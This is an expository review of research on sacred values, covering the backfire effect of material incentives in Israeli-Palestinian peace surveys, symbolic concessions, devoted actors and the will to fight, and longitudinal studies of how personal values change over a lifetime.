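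Bartels and Medin suggest that asking for a single limit makes people consider whether to do any harm at all, while a series of numbers leads them to compare totals. They borrow Daniel Kahneman's analogy of someone who may refuse to sell an heirloom at any price but, after deciding to sell, insists on a good price out of respect for it. Baron objected that students who answered yes throughout might have preferred acting to standing by, without considering the number of fish. That is possible, since Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, found that people with protected values often felt a duty to act. These people's values were also steadier than Baron's experiments would suggest. They gave the same answers whether a problem described outcomes as gains or losses, while people with few protected values were easily swayed by the wording.

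### Peace deals with and without money

The participants in those American experiments had little at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) built experiments into surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

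All the participants opposed the compromises in question. Some also refused any trade over the issue, however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call these participants moral absolutists. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about the Land of Israel, 54% of the students about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about 80% of the refugees about the right of return.

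Ginges and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read one of three versions of a peace deal. In the taboo version, the participant's own side gave up or acknowledged something in exchange for peace and a two-state solution. The incentive version added money or a promise of safety and prosperity to this deal. The symbolic version instead added a concession by the other side over one of its own sacred values. The researchers designed these concessions to bring no material gain. Each survey contained two such experiments.

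| Who answered | What their side would do | Added incentive | Symbolic concession by the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
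| Settlers | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers | Recognise the right of return as historically legitimate, without admitting refugees | Israelis live in peace and prosperity | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
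| Refugees | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel and settle only in Palestine | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity | Israel recognises the right of return as historically legitimate |

Students and settlers who opposed a compromise but didn't hold the issue sacred were less angry and less supportive of violent opposition when the deal included an incentive. Among absolutists, who did hold the issue sacred, the incentive increased both outrage and support for violence. Researchers call this the backfire effect, and absolutist refugees showed it too.

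Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Compared with the plain taboo deal, they multiplied the odds that absolutist students would react with intense anger and disgust by 0.52, the odds that absolutist settlers would strongly support a violent response by 0.25, and the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack by 0.52. For example, if 20 in 100 students reacted with intense anger to the plain deal, a factor of 0.52 would lower that to about 11 in 100, and a factor of 0.25 would lower it to about 6.

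The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that a deal would succeed. Participants apparently cared about the gesture itself, not just what they could infer from it about the other side's plans.

### How far to trust the backfire effect

Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which check for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p value. This hardly matters for the backfire effect, because even the weakest result for students and settlers (p = .0065) would remain significant if doubled. But the effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' average support for violence had a p value of only about .06. The factor of 0.25 for extreme support among settlers is more convincing, although the printed p value of .003 doesn't match the test statistic, which corresponds to about .009. Ginges and colleagues report that concessions reduced outrage among the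 students but give no such result for violence.

The deals were hypothetical, and nobody had to vote, march or leave home because of an answer. Some of the violence questions were even further removed from behaviour, because they asked participants to predict how much their own group would support violent opposition. Absolutists may also have used the offer of money to show the pollster that they couldn't be bought.

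Participants were randomly assigned to read about an incentive, so the incentive caused the extra anger among absolutists. But absolutists may have differed from other participants in other ways, such as their religion or how much they trusted the people making the offer. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe villagers in Kashmir who pointed to American helicopters and aid signs after the 2005 earthquake as evidence that the United States was trying to buy their support, while they praised Cuban doctors who came and left without publicity. Distrust of the payer could explain why students disliked money from Israel, but it is less likely to explain why settlers reacted badly to money from the United States or to a promise of peace.

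Morteza Dehghani and colleagues reported a similar result from Iran in 2010. A fairly small share of Iranians treated nuclear energy as a sacred value, and they disapproved more strongly of a deal to give it up when it came with economic incentives. The pattern did not hold for nuclear weapons. Since Atran, Ginges and Medin worked on both projects, a replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

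Atran and Axelrod report a further hint from conversations in 2005 with families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers. When asked how much society should pay a bomber's family, people found 100,000 dinars less acceptable than 10,000, and a million much less acceptable still. A small sum could replace a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large one would suggest that the bomber had died for money.

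### Apologies and reframing

In February 2007, members of the same group put similar proposals to political leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) reports that the leaders reacted to money much as the survey participants had. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, refused peace without a right of return, and refused more emphatically when the offer included American aid for rebuilding: "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology was important, "but only as a beginning", because people had lost houses and land. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said he would seriously consider a two-state solution if all the major Palestinian factions recognised the right of the Jewish people to a state. He added conditions about textbooks and about keeping missiles out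 of range of the airport.

Leaders have reasons to sound firm in front of people who brief governments, and Baron and Leshner note that negotiators expect each other to exaggerate at the start. Still, the leaders' answers suggest that a symbolic concession opens talks about material things rather than replacing them. Atran and colleagues cite Israel's dealings with West Germany as a precedent. Israel was desperately short of money after its founding in 1948, but it would not discuss compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany had publicly expressed contrition.

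A half-hearted gesture can do harm. An Iranian former diplomat told the researchers that Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, seemed to apologise to Iran in 2000 but then complained that unelected officials controlled its army and courts. Iran's leaders took this as a call for a coup.

Atran and Axelrod advise negotiators to show respect for the other side's values and to apologise for what they sincerely regret. They also suggest dropping outdated claims from a sacred value, making use of its vagueness, and temporarily agreeing on which of two values comes first. In May 2007, for example, they proposed that Hamas renounce the article of its covenant that cites an antisemitic forgery, and that Israel renounce the old slogan about "a land without people". Leaders on both sides acknowledged that they would be giving up a falsehood, but fighting in Gaza ended the discussion.

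These methods mostly change what people think a value requires, without changing the value itself. If Hamas had dropped the article, its members could still have cared about Palestine as much as before. A successful reframing would therefore be poor evidence that a sacred value had become less important to them.

### Evidence from brain scans

To avoid relying only on what people say about their values, Gregory Berns and colleagues scanned people's brains and offered them real money. In *The price of your soul* (2012), they showed American adults statements ranging from trivial preferences, such as drinking tea, to positions on abortion. After the scan, participants could sell a statement they had endorsed for up to $100 by signing a document that said the opposite, or they could refuse. The researchers treated a statement as sacred if the participant refused to sell it.

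During the scan, these statements had been associated with more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which other studies link to judgments of right and wrong, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which they link to retrieving rules. Berns and colleagues concluded that people process sacred values as rules rather than as costs and benefits, which is consistent with what Baron and Spranca proposed.

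The sale is better evidence than most surveys provide, because people who refused gave up real money. But the offers only went up to $100, and someone who won't sign away a belief for $100 might do so for $100,000. The scans can't show whether people would refuse larger offers. Both brain areas are active in many other tasks, so activity there doesn't prove that someone is following a rule, and a rule that comes readily to mind may still have exceptions.

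### Prices and matching losses

The disagreement probably arises partly because the studies questioned different kinds of people. Asked much the same question, a Philadelphia student might say they would never accept tuna fishing that kills dolphins, whatever the benefits, and a settler might say the same about giving up the disputed land their home stands on. But the student may never have considered the issue until the interviewer raised it, while the settler has built a life around it, among neighbours who have done the same. It would not be surprising if the student were more willing to compromise.

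Baron and Leshner asked students to think of exceptions to their values, while Ginges and colleagues offered settlers specific deals. Because the studies differed in both participants and method, nobody has quite shown that the difference in participants explains the difference in results. If settlers had spent ten minutes imagining what might justify giving up land, some might have thought of something, such as saving Jewish lives. Students might well have been offended by an offer of cash to stop worrying about dolphins.

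The results also conflict less than they seem to. The students mostly made exceptions to save more of the same thing, and seldom for economic benefits. The absolutists in the peace surveys reacted badly to money, but less badly when the other side also gave up something sacred. Both groups were more open to an exchange when both sides of it were sacred. In Fiske and Tetlock's terms, a payment applies market pricing, while a concession from each side is equality matching.

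However, people can react more calmly to a deal and still reject it. Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, so their results don't show how many absolutists would have accepted a deal with a symbolic concession.

The backfire effect is also a problem for all three of the simple models of priority. A payment should make a compromise more attractive under a weighted sum, and at worst make no difference under a strict ordering or a threshold. To produce a backfire, the payment must cause some offence of its own, so that a compromise with a cost of c and a payment of m is worth

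V = m − c − t(m),

where t(m) is the offence that a payment of m causes. A fixed offence, like the taboo penalty in Chorus and colleagues' model, leaves the value with a price, though a high one. If the offence grows at least as fast as the payment, no sum will ever help.

Ginges and colleagues compared a deal with an incentive to the same deal without one, but they did not vary the size of the payment, so their results fit either possibility. The conversations about bombers' families suggest that larger sums cause more offence, but the people in them were judging what a community should pay, not what they would accept to give something up themselves. An experiment that offered absolutists a range of sums, with and without an apology first, could distinguish between the two possibilities. It would also test whether money that offends people on its own becomes acceptable once the other side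 has conceded something sacred, as happened between Israel and West Germany.

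## How does a preference become sacred, and how does it stop being so?

In 1930, Mohandas Gandhi led a march to the sea to make salt in defiance of a British tax. Salt was an ordinary household good, but many Indians came to treat the right to make it as part of their claim to govern themselves. When something becomes sacred in this way, people who would once have bargained over it start refusing to.

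Researchers know more about how preferences become sacred than about how they stop being sacred. Even on how they become sacred, most studies compare people who hold a sacred value with people who don't, and very few follow people while the change happens.

### Threat and ritual

Hammad Sheikh and colleagues, in *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (2012), proposed that political issues can become sacred through ritual, much as believers treat ordinary water differently once a priest has used it in a ceremony. They suggested that when another group threatens something, people bring it into their prayers and ceremonies, and it takes on the status of the religious things around it. If so, threat should have the strongest effect on people who often take part in rituals.

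They tested this by following 600 young Palestinians, who were 8, 11 or 14 at the start. In 2006, 2007 and 2008, the participants said how often they prayed and went to a mosque, and how far they agreed that "Palestinians must always be fearful of danger to their security and safety". In 2011, they said whether Palestinians should consider compromising on three issues if the benefits were great enough. On each issue, more than 80% rejected compromise however great the benefits.

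The table shows predicted refusal rates, calculated from the published regression coefficients, for participants one standard deviation above or below average on ritual and on threat.

| Issue | Less ritual, low threat | Less ritual, high threat | More ritual, low threat | More ritual, high threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty over East Jerusalem | 88% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Refugees' right of return | 82% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
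| Refusing to recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel | 84% | 85% | 90% | 87% |

Among participants who took part in more rituals, feeling threatened was associated with a rise of 11 or 12 points on Jerusalem and the right of return. Among those who took part in fewer, it made almost no difference. The statistical evidence is good for Jerusalem (p = .004) and borderline for the right of return (p = .050). The third issue shows no such pattern.

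Ritual and threat came years before the refusals, which slightly strengthens the case that they caused them. But the researchers measured refusal only once, so some participants may have held these issues sacred all along, perhaps because they had parents who did, and who also took them to the mosque and warned them about danger.

Two American studies in the same article looked at ritual without threat. In one, 334 adults chose between opposing statements and said whether they would switch sides for money. On average they refused for 22 of the 31 statements, which included being a Mac or a PC person. Refusal was slightly more common among people who prayed and worshipped more often (r = .10, or about 1% of the variation). In the other study, 56 people in New York considered 20 issues. Those who first answered questions about their own religious practice refused to trade on an average of 15.9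 issues, compared with 13.5 for those who answered them afterwards (d = 0.53, one-tailed p = .033).

Thinking about religion probably made people answer more firmly, much as Baron and Leshner's participants became stricter about risks after declaring their values. It seems unlikely that a few questions gave anyone two new sacred values in five minutes.

### Iran's nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme is a better test of how quickly an issue can become sacred than Jerusalem, which has been holy for a very long time. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,418 Iranians online about nuclear energy and another 579 about nuclear weapons. In the first group, 14% opposed giving up the energy programme however great the benefits, and 13% of the second group said the same about a weapons programme.

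Across both surveys, these people were much more religious than the rest (by about 0.6 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics) and only slightly more nationalistic (by about 0.15). Absolute refusal was more common inside Iran than among Iranians abroad (15.4% against 10.0%), and within Iran it was more common in rural provinces than in urban ones (18.1% against 13.2%). Officials had been describing the programme in sacred terms for years. The economics minister, for example, compared international sanctions to those that Muhammad and his followers endured. People in rural areas had less access to Western media, so the pattern fits the idea that official rhetoric helped to spread the value. The same pattern would also appear if supporters of the government were just repeating its position.

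Since 83% of the respondents were men and at least three-quarters had a degree, the survey can't show how many Iranians held the value. It also measured them only once. Dehghani and colleagues reasonably infer that the value is recent because the dispute is, but national sovereignty may have been sacred to these people long before. They may have come to see the nuclear programme as part of it, which would mean that their view of what sovereignty requires changed but their values didn't. In support of this, respondents associated nuclear energy more strongly than weapons with national value, religious duty and the respect of other countries. This difference may also explain why the backfire effect did not extend to weapons, and it suggests that the same refusal on a questionnaire can reflect different kinds of commitment.

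### Social exclusion

Researchers can change people's circumstances and then check whether they treat an issue differently. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018) did this with 38 young Muslim men in and around Barcelona who had expressed willingness to take part in or assist jihadist violence. The men played a computer ball-tossing game in which the other players soon stopped throwing the ball to some of them. The men then rated their willingness to fight and die for various values while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

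Sacred values, such as opposition to cartoons of Muhammad, were associated with more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps with the area that Berns and colleagues linked to retrieving rules. Among the excluded men, issues they cared about but did not hold sacred, such as whether women wear the veil, also produced more of this activity. *What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that exclusion also made participants more willing to make sacrifices for these issues.

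Atran describes this as the non-sacred values becoming sacred, which seems too strong. To show that an issue has become sacred, researchers would need to find that someone who was previously willing to trade it now refuses. A change in brain activity after a few minutes of being ignored doesn't show this, especially in a small group of men whom the researchers chose for their unusual views. The experiment does show that exclusion can temporarily make people respond to an ordinary issue more as they do to a sacred one.

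### When a taste becomes a moral matter

Most people who stop eating meat don't do it because of a threat to their group. The psychologist Paul Rozin called the process by which a preference becomes a moral value "moralization". One of his main examples was smoking, which many Americans once saw as a personal habit before they came to disapprove of smokers. In a 1997 study by Rozin and colleagues, vegetarians who avoided meat for moral reasons found it more disgusting than those who avoided it for their health, and gave more reasons for avoiding it.

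That comparison leaves open whether the disgust came before the moral view or after it. Matthew Feinberg and colleagues followed people over time in *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (2019). In one study, they tracked students through a university course that dealt with the suffering of farm animals. In two others, participants watched a short series of upsetting videos the researchers had put together. In all three, the researchers measured participants' emotions and beliefs about meat several times.

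Participants who came to see eating meat as a moral issue tended to feel guilt or disgust when they thought about meat, and to connect it with a principle they already held, such as that causing needless suffering is wrong. Feinberg and colleagues call making this connection "moral piggybacking". People whose morality was central to their identity also moralized more readily. The researchers measured these feelings and connections but didn't induce them, so both may partly be signs that a person had already changed their mind.

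Piggybacking resembles what may have happened in Iran, where people connected a nuclear power programme with sovereignty and religion, and what Sheikh and colleagues think happens in ritual. In each case, a new issue gains sacred status from something already sacred. Disgust has less general support as an explanation. In Sheikh's survey of American adults, people who were easily disgusted had no more sacred values than others, though disgust at a particular thing may still matter.

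Moralizing an issue is a smaller step than making it sacred. Someone can believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it to avoid embarrassing a host, but a person for whom avoiding meat was sacred would refuse.

How a preference stops being sacred has received much less attention, and *Religion, group threat and sacred values* states that researchers did not yet know how it happens. Gallup's polls found that 59% of Americans considered divorce morally acceptable in 2001, and about three-quarters did by the late 2010s. But the polls questioned different people each year, so older people who disapproved may have died while more accepting people reached adulthood, without anyone changing their mind. Someone who now finds divorce acceptable may also still think of it as a moral question.

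### Devoted actors

In *The Devoted Actor*, Atran argues that people become willing to die for a sacred value only if they also experience identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that its fate feels like their own. Researchers measure this by showing people pictures of a small circle labelled "me" and a large one labelled with the group's name, overlapping to different degrees. They count a person as fused only if that person picks the picture where the small circle lies entirely inside the large one. A devoted actor is someone who is fused with a group and shares a sacred value with it.

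The account predicts an interaction. In a simple version,

willingness to sacrifice = a + b × S + c × F + d × (S × F),

where S is 1 for someone who holds the value sacred and F is 1 for someone who is fused with the group. If b and c are each half a point and d is one point, then either ingredient alone adds half a point, but both together add two. Sheikh, Gómez and Atran (2016) reported this pattern in Morocco and Spain, and Atran has since added surveys from Gaza and Taiwan.

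| Where and when | Sacred value | Fused with | Share who were devoted actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, 2014 | Strict Islamic law | A family-like group of comrades | About a third |
| Spain, 2014 | Democracy | Spain | 12% |
| Gaza, 2025 | Islamic law as the law of the land | Palestine | About a fifth |
| Taiwanese reservists, first responders and other key personnel, 2025 | Democracy | Taiwan | 49% |

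In Morocco and Gaza, only devoted actors scored above the midpoint of the scale, where people are more willing than unwilling to make sacrifices. In Spain, even devoted actors scored below the midpoint, and they were more willing than others only after a reminder of terrorism. A later Spanish experiment with 816 people assigned that reminder at random and found the same pattern, but the combination of threat, fusion and sacredness explained only about 2% of the variation in willingness.

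### Family or cause

In early 2016, Gómez, López-Rodríguez and colleagues went to the front line in Iraq and interviewed 56 men who had fought the Islamic State around the village of Kudilah (*The devoted actor's will to fight*, 2017). The men were 19 Kurdish Peshmerga, 17 Kurds in the Iraqi army and 20 Sunni Arab militiamen. Most Peshmerga named "Kurdeity" as sacred, meaning Kurdish language, heritage and land. The militiamen most often named the unity of Iraq.

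The researchers made each man choose between his most important values and the groups he was fused with. Of the men, 86% chose a value over a group at least once, and 59% chose a value over their family at least once. When 545 people in Spain faced a similar choice, most of those who had named their family as their closest group put their family first. In both places, people who put the value first were willing to sacrifice more for it. The difference was large among the fighters (roughly one standard deviation) and small among the Spaniards.

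Part of that difference may come from how the researchers measured sacrifice. The fighters said which of five sacrifices they would make for their values, including letting their family suffer. The Spanish list included letting one's children suffer physical punishment. A man who has just put Kurdistan before his family will naturally say he would let them suffer, whatever he thinks about the other items.

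Because all 56 fighters were devoted actors, the interviews can't show that devoted actors fight harder than other soldiers. They also can't show when the men's priorities formed. Men who already put the cause first may have been more likely to volunteer, or months of fighting may have changed their priorities. More than 90% were fused with their families, so choosing the cause over family doesn't mean that family had come to matter little to them. Gómez and colleagues note that fighters became very emotional when they discussed these choices, as one would expect with a tragic trade-off.

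The fighters' answers had some connection with their behaviour. About half had been wounded, and those men expressed more willingness to make sacrifices than the others. This is better evidence than most surveys provide, though being wounded might itself deepen a man's commitment.

### What causes what?

When researchers showed Islamic State and Kurdish PKK fighters a tablet for rating each army's physical strength, some threw it down and said that only spiritual strength mattered. The researchers then added "spiritual formidability", the perceived strength of a group's conviction, to their theory. In *Transcultural pathways to the will to fight*, Gómez, Vázquez and Atran (2023) combined 31 studies from nine countries with nearly 12,000 participants, including prisoners, refugees, American air force cadets and Ukrainians before and during the Russian invasion. They propose that people who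 are fused with a group see it as spiritually strong, which leads them to trust it, and that this trust makes them willing to fight for it.

In 17 of the studies, the researchers tested the whole chain and found a significant link from fusion to willingness through both steps. They measure this link by multiplying the slopes of perceived strength on fusion, trust on perceived strength, and willingness on trust. But nearly all the data came from single questionnaires, and a positive product doesn't establish the order of the steps. Deciding to make sacrifices for their country may lead people to see it as strong and trustworthy. Atran nevertheless calls the chain a validated causal model.

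The 2023 paper includes two true experiments. In one, 476 Spaniards read that most of their compatriots considered Spain either spiritually strong or weak, and those who read "strong" were more willing to make sacrifices for it. The difference explained about 5% of the variation in willingness. In the other, 611 people read either a report that most Spaniards had great confidence in their country or an unrelated report about electric cars. Average willingness was 1.08 in the first group and 0.74 in the second.

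Chinchilla and Gómez (2025), in *Spiritual Formidability Predicts the Will to Self-sacrifice Through Collective Narcissism*, suggest a less flattering explanation than trust for why people who see their group as spiritually strong are willing to make sacrifices for it. They point to collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional and that others fail to appreciate it. In surveys of 70 street gang members, 47 members of other criminal bands and 88 jihadists in Spanish prisons, those who saw their group as spiritually stronger were more narcissistic about it and more willing to make sacrifices. In an experiment with 457 Spaniards during the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers told half of them that their compatriots saw Spain as spiritually strong. This raised collective narcissism from 2.08 to 2.59 and willingness to make sacrifices from 0.65 to 0.94, on scales from 0 to 6.

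What people hear about their group's strength affects how much they say they would sacrifice, at least slightly. But even after encouraging news, the average participant was far from agreeing to sacrifice anything. None of these experiments changed how fused people were or whether they held a value sacred, the two causes at the centre of the theory. The 2023 paper doesn't measure sacredness directly. It uses fusion with a value as a stand-in because the two were correlated in earlier research, so it can't show what happens when someone starts or stops refusing to trade a value.

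### Less willing to fight, or less committed?

The best-known experiment on loosening commitment to sacred values also took place in Barcelona. In *Neuroimaging "will to fight" for sacred values* (2019), Nafees Hamid and colleagues scanned 30 Pakistani men who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group associated with al-Qaeda. The men rated how willing they were to fight and die for sacred and non-sacred values, then saw ratings that the researchers attributed to their peers. When the peers appeared less willing to fight, the men tended to lower their own ratings, even for sacred values.

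This finding suggests that a community can dissuade its members from violence without their giving up their beliefs. But it concerns what the men would do for a value, and the researchers did not test whether they had become more willing to trade it. A man may decide that cartoons of Muhammad don't justify violence and still refuse any amount of money to accept them. The men may also have lowered their ratings only to fit in.

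People can become less willing to sacrifice for a value for reasons that have little to do with their commitment to it. In two of the Spanish studies from 2017, participants who saw the Islamic State as spiritually strong were the least willing to sacrifice for democracy. Gómez and colleagues link this to fear, and there is no reason to think these people had come to care less about democracy.

People can also turn against a group and still hold its values. In camps for displaced people in Iraq, researchers met Sunni Arabs who had welcomed the Islamic State but came to see it as brutal and corrupt. Atran reports that most still wanted Islamic law and a caliphate. Similarly, the 2025 survey in Gaza found reduced support for the Hamas leadership, but majorities were committed to several of the ideals it stands for. Neither study followed the same people from before the war, so neither can show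 that individuals' commitments stayed constant.

Sacred commitments may actually have weakened among some prisoners in Spain. Over an average of nearly five years after sentencing, members of Latino gangs reported becoming less fused with their gang and with honour, their main value. Jihadists reported no such decline in their attachment to Islam or to other Muslims. Both groups lived apart from their comrades, so separation alone doesn't explain the difference. However, prisoners may have other reasons to describe themselves as reformed, and gang members who are less fused with honour may still refuse to trade it for money.

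Chinchilla and Gómez propose three ways to make sacrifice and violence less attractive: pointing out where a group fails to live up to its values, spreading the message that all groups have values they would fight for, and presenting negotiation and peace as signs of spiritual strength. They expect committed members to reject criticism of their group, so they have more hope for the other two. They haven't tested any of the three. If presenting peace as a sign of strength did work, it might do so without weakening the values themselves, like the reframing that negotiators use.

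## How much do values change over a life, and by what processes?

Few studies of sacred values have questioned the same people twice, so it is hard to say when a commitment hardened or weakened. Researchers have followed ordinary values for much longer, in one case for 26 years.

Researchers used to expect people's values to change little after early adulthood. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, trace this belief to Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick's "impressionable years" hypothesis and to the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's work on "formative years". On this view, a society's values change mainly because young people with different values replace the old. Early studies seemed to support this view. In groups not going through any particular upheaval, the correlation between two measurements of the same value was about .90 after a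 month and about .60 after two years. But a correlation can stay high even if everyone's values shift in the same direction, and two years is too short to show how much values change over a life.

### What the long panels found

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. They compared each person's ranking of nine values at the beginning and at the end. The average correlation was .61, where 1 would mean that the order had not changed. It was .48 for Millennials, born between 1980 and 1992, and .64 for baby boomers. A quarter of participants had a correlation below .47, and one person's order had almost completely reversed (−.97).

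Millennials came to rate security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence as more important, and stimulation and power as less important. The published estimates imply that their rating of stimulation fell by a little over half a point on a seven-point scale over 12 years. Older generations changed less, and the oldest hardly changed on average.

Some of the individual movement is probably noise. In Leijen and colleagues' data, the correlation between participants' earlier and later rank order on each value averaged .53 after one year and .44 after twelve. Steady drift should have lowered it much further over the extra eleven years. If hardly anyone really changed in the first year, the .53 mostly reflects how unreliable a short questionnaire is, and dividing .44 by .53 gives a twelve-year stability of about .83. That leaves room for real change, but much less than the raw .44 suggests.

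The same caution applies to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024), which used the same panel but included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70. About half of the variation in the data was between people, and the other half was within the same person's answers over time. The average trends were tiny. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or less than a quarter of a standard deviation over 11 years, and stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 a year. Individual differences in these trends explained only about 2% of the variation, so most of the change within people was either short-term fluctuation or noise.

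The two Dutch studies also disagree about why older and younger people have different values. Leijen and colleagues mostly credit the generation people were born into, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu mostly credit age. More data from the same panel may not settle this, because

age = year of survey − year of birth,

so any model has to make an assumption about one of the three before it can estimate the other two. Hedonism is the clearest case of a generational difference. Younger generations cared much more about it than older ones, but Leijen and colleagues found that it did not change over the 12 years in any generation.

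Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels. One followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from their late twenties to their mid-forties, and the other surveyed 7,833 people from the general population between 1990 and 2016. In both, conservation and self-transcendence became more important with age and self-enhancement became less so. The activists' average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale, about 0.4 standard deviations in 18 years. Openness to change fell among the activists in their thirties and then recovered, whereas in the general population it fell and did not recover.

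The general survey was not designed to measure Schwartz's values, and its two questions about conservation were how important it was to have a happy relationship and to have children. A rise in those answers between the ages of 21 and 45 may show only that people were starting families. The activists answered questions about social order, politeness and tradition, so the rise among them is better evidence, though they were an unusual group. Together, the panels show that values keep changing after 25, but that the average adult changes slowly and mostly before 40.

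### Which values change together, and in whom

Bardi and colleagues found that opposing values tend to change in opposite directions. They studied 811 pupils in and around Germany over nine months, 129 British students over a year, another 119 over three months, and 135 Australian adults over two years. They subtracted each person's first score on each value from the second, then checked which changes tended to occur together. When they plotted the results, the changes formed roughly the same circle as the values themselves.

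The changes did not fit the circle perfectly. Its two main dimensions explained only 33% to 36% of the variation in the changes, and three of the four studies had one value clearly out of place. Among the students measured after three months, those who came to value stimulation more tended to value hedonism less, although the two are neighbours on the circle. Each study measured values only twice, so Bardi and colleagues could not tell lasting changes from temporary ones.

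The Australian study included a checklist of 33 life events, each worth from 20 points (changing schools) to 100 (the death of a spouse). People with higher totals had changed more (r = .25), and older people had changed slightly less (r = −.15). When both were analyzed together, events still predicted change, but the effect of age was only marginal. A correlation of .25 means that events accounted for only about 6% of the differences in how much people changed.

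Tradition was the only individual value that changed significantly more in people who had been through more upheaval, and it did not change in a consistent direction. Bardi and colleagues suggest that a severe shock makes some people more devout and leads others to give up their faith.

When a person's own values conflict, they also seem more likely to change. *Value incoherence precedes value change* found this in children and adolescents, whose values change more readily than those of adults. The 13 samples came from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, and their average age at the start ranged from 6 to 15. For each sample, the researchers placed all the values and children on one map, with each child nearest to the values they rated highest. A child who cared a lot about achievement but very little about power, which is next to it on the map, would fit badly anywhere.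 The researchers treated a worse fit as a sign of more incoherent values.

Of 88 correlations between incoherence at the start and later change, using several measures of each, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The average correlations were .29 to .40 when the map came from the children's own sample, and .15 to .20 when it was Schwartz's theoretical circle. Perhaps what matters to a child is organising their values differently from the people around them. The effect was about as strong in young children as in teenagers.

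Careless answers may explain part of this result. The correlations were weaker when the researchers measured change as a trend over three or more surveys, which evens out such answers, than when they measured it as the difference between two. But the trends came from only nine of the samples, so the comparison isn't exact. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance, which matters because incoherence and change can each be defined in several ways.

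### An automatic path and an effortful one

In *The Dual Route to Value Change* (2011), Anat Bardi and Robin Goodwin propose that values change along two paths. On the automatic path, a person's surroundings keep bringing a value to mind, and it gains importance without deliberate thought. On the effortful path, something makes the person consciously reconsider a value. They describe five things that can start a change in values.

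| Facilitator | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priming | Cues bring a value to mind, often without the person noticing | An office covers its walls with slogans about ambition |
| Adaptation | People adjust their values to what a new situation demands or allows | A new parent starts to care more about safety |
| Identification | People adopt the values of a group or role they feel part of | A recruit comes to think of herself as a police officer |
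| Consistency maintenance | People notice a conflict between their values, or between a value and their behaviour, and try to remove it | A man who values equality realises that he leaves all the housework to his wife |
| Direct persuasion | Someone argues that a value deserves more or less weight | A teacher makes the case for tolerance |

Priming works automatically and direct persuasion takes effort, while adaptation and identification can happen either way. The model helps sort explanations, but it does not predict how large a change will be, and the processes are hard to tell apart in practice. If a migrant comes to share the values of her new country, a researcher can't tell from a questionnaire whether she adapted to its demands or began to identify with its people.

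She may also have held those values before she left. In *Value stability and change during self-chosen life transitions* (2014), Bardi, Goodwin and others followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation soon after they entered it, which suggests that they had chosen it partly because of those values. Further change was clearest among the migrants, whose lives had changed the most. So a study that compares police officers with other people, or emigrants with those who stayed, will overstate how much the experience changed people's values.

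### Deliberate attempts to change values

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide who has the experience. Milton Rokeach, whose list of values Schwartz later built on, thought that people change when they become dissatisfied with an inconsistency in themselves. In the late 1960s, he asked students at Michigan State University to rank 18 values. He then showed some of them that earlier students had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, and suggested that students cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations tended to rank equality higher. A control group only ranked the values.

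The students who saw the comparison moved equality and freedom up their lists, and they still ranked them higher 15 to 17 months later. They were also more likely to respond when the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, wrote to invite them to join. They had no reason to connect this letter with the experiment, so their replies suggest they hadn't just told Rokeach what he wanted to hear. But a student who joined may have cared just as much about equality before the experiment, and only realised afterwards what that commitment required him to do.

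In 1979, Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube tried the method on television. *The Great American Values Test* was a half-hour programme that encouraged viewers to think about freedom, equality and the beauty of nature. Three stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State showed it at the same time, while viewers in nearby Yakima could not see it. Some weeks later, organisations working for racial equality, women's sport and the environment asked residents for money. People who had watched the whole programme without interruption gave several times as much as those who had not.

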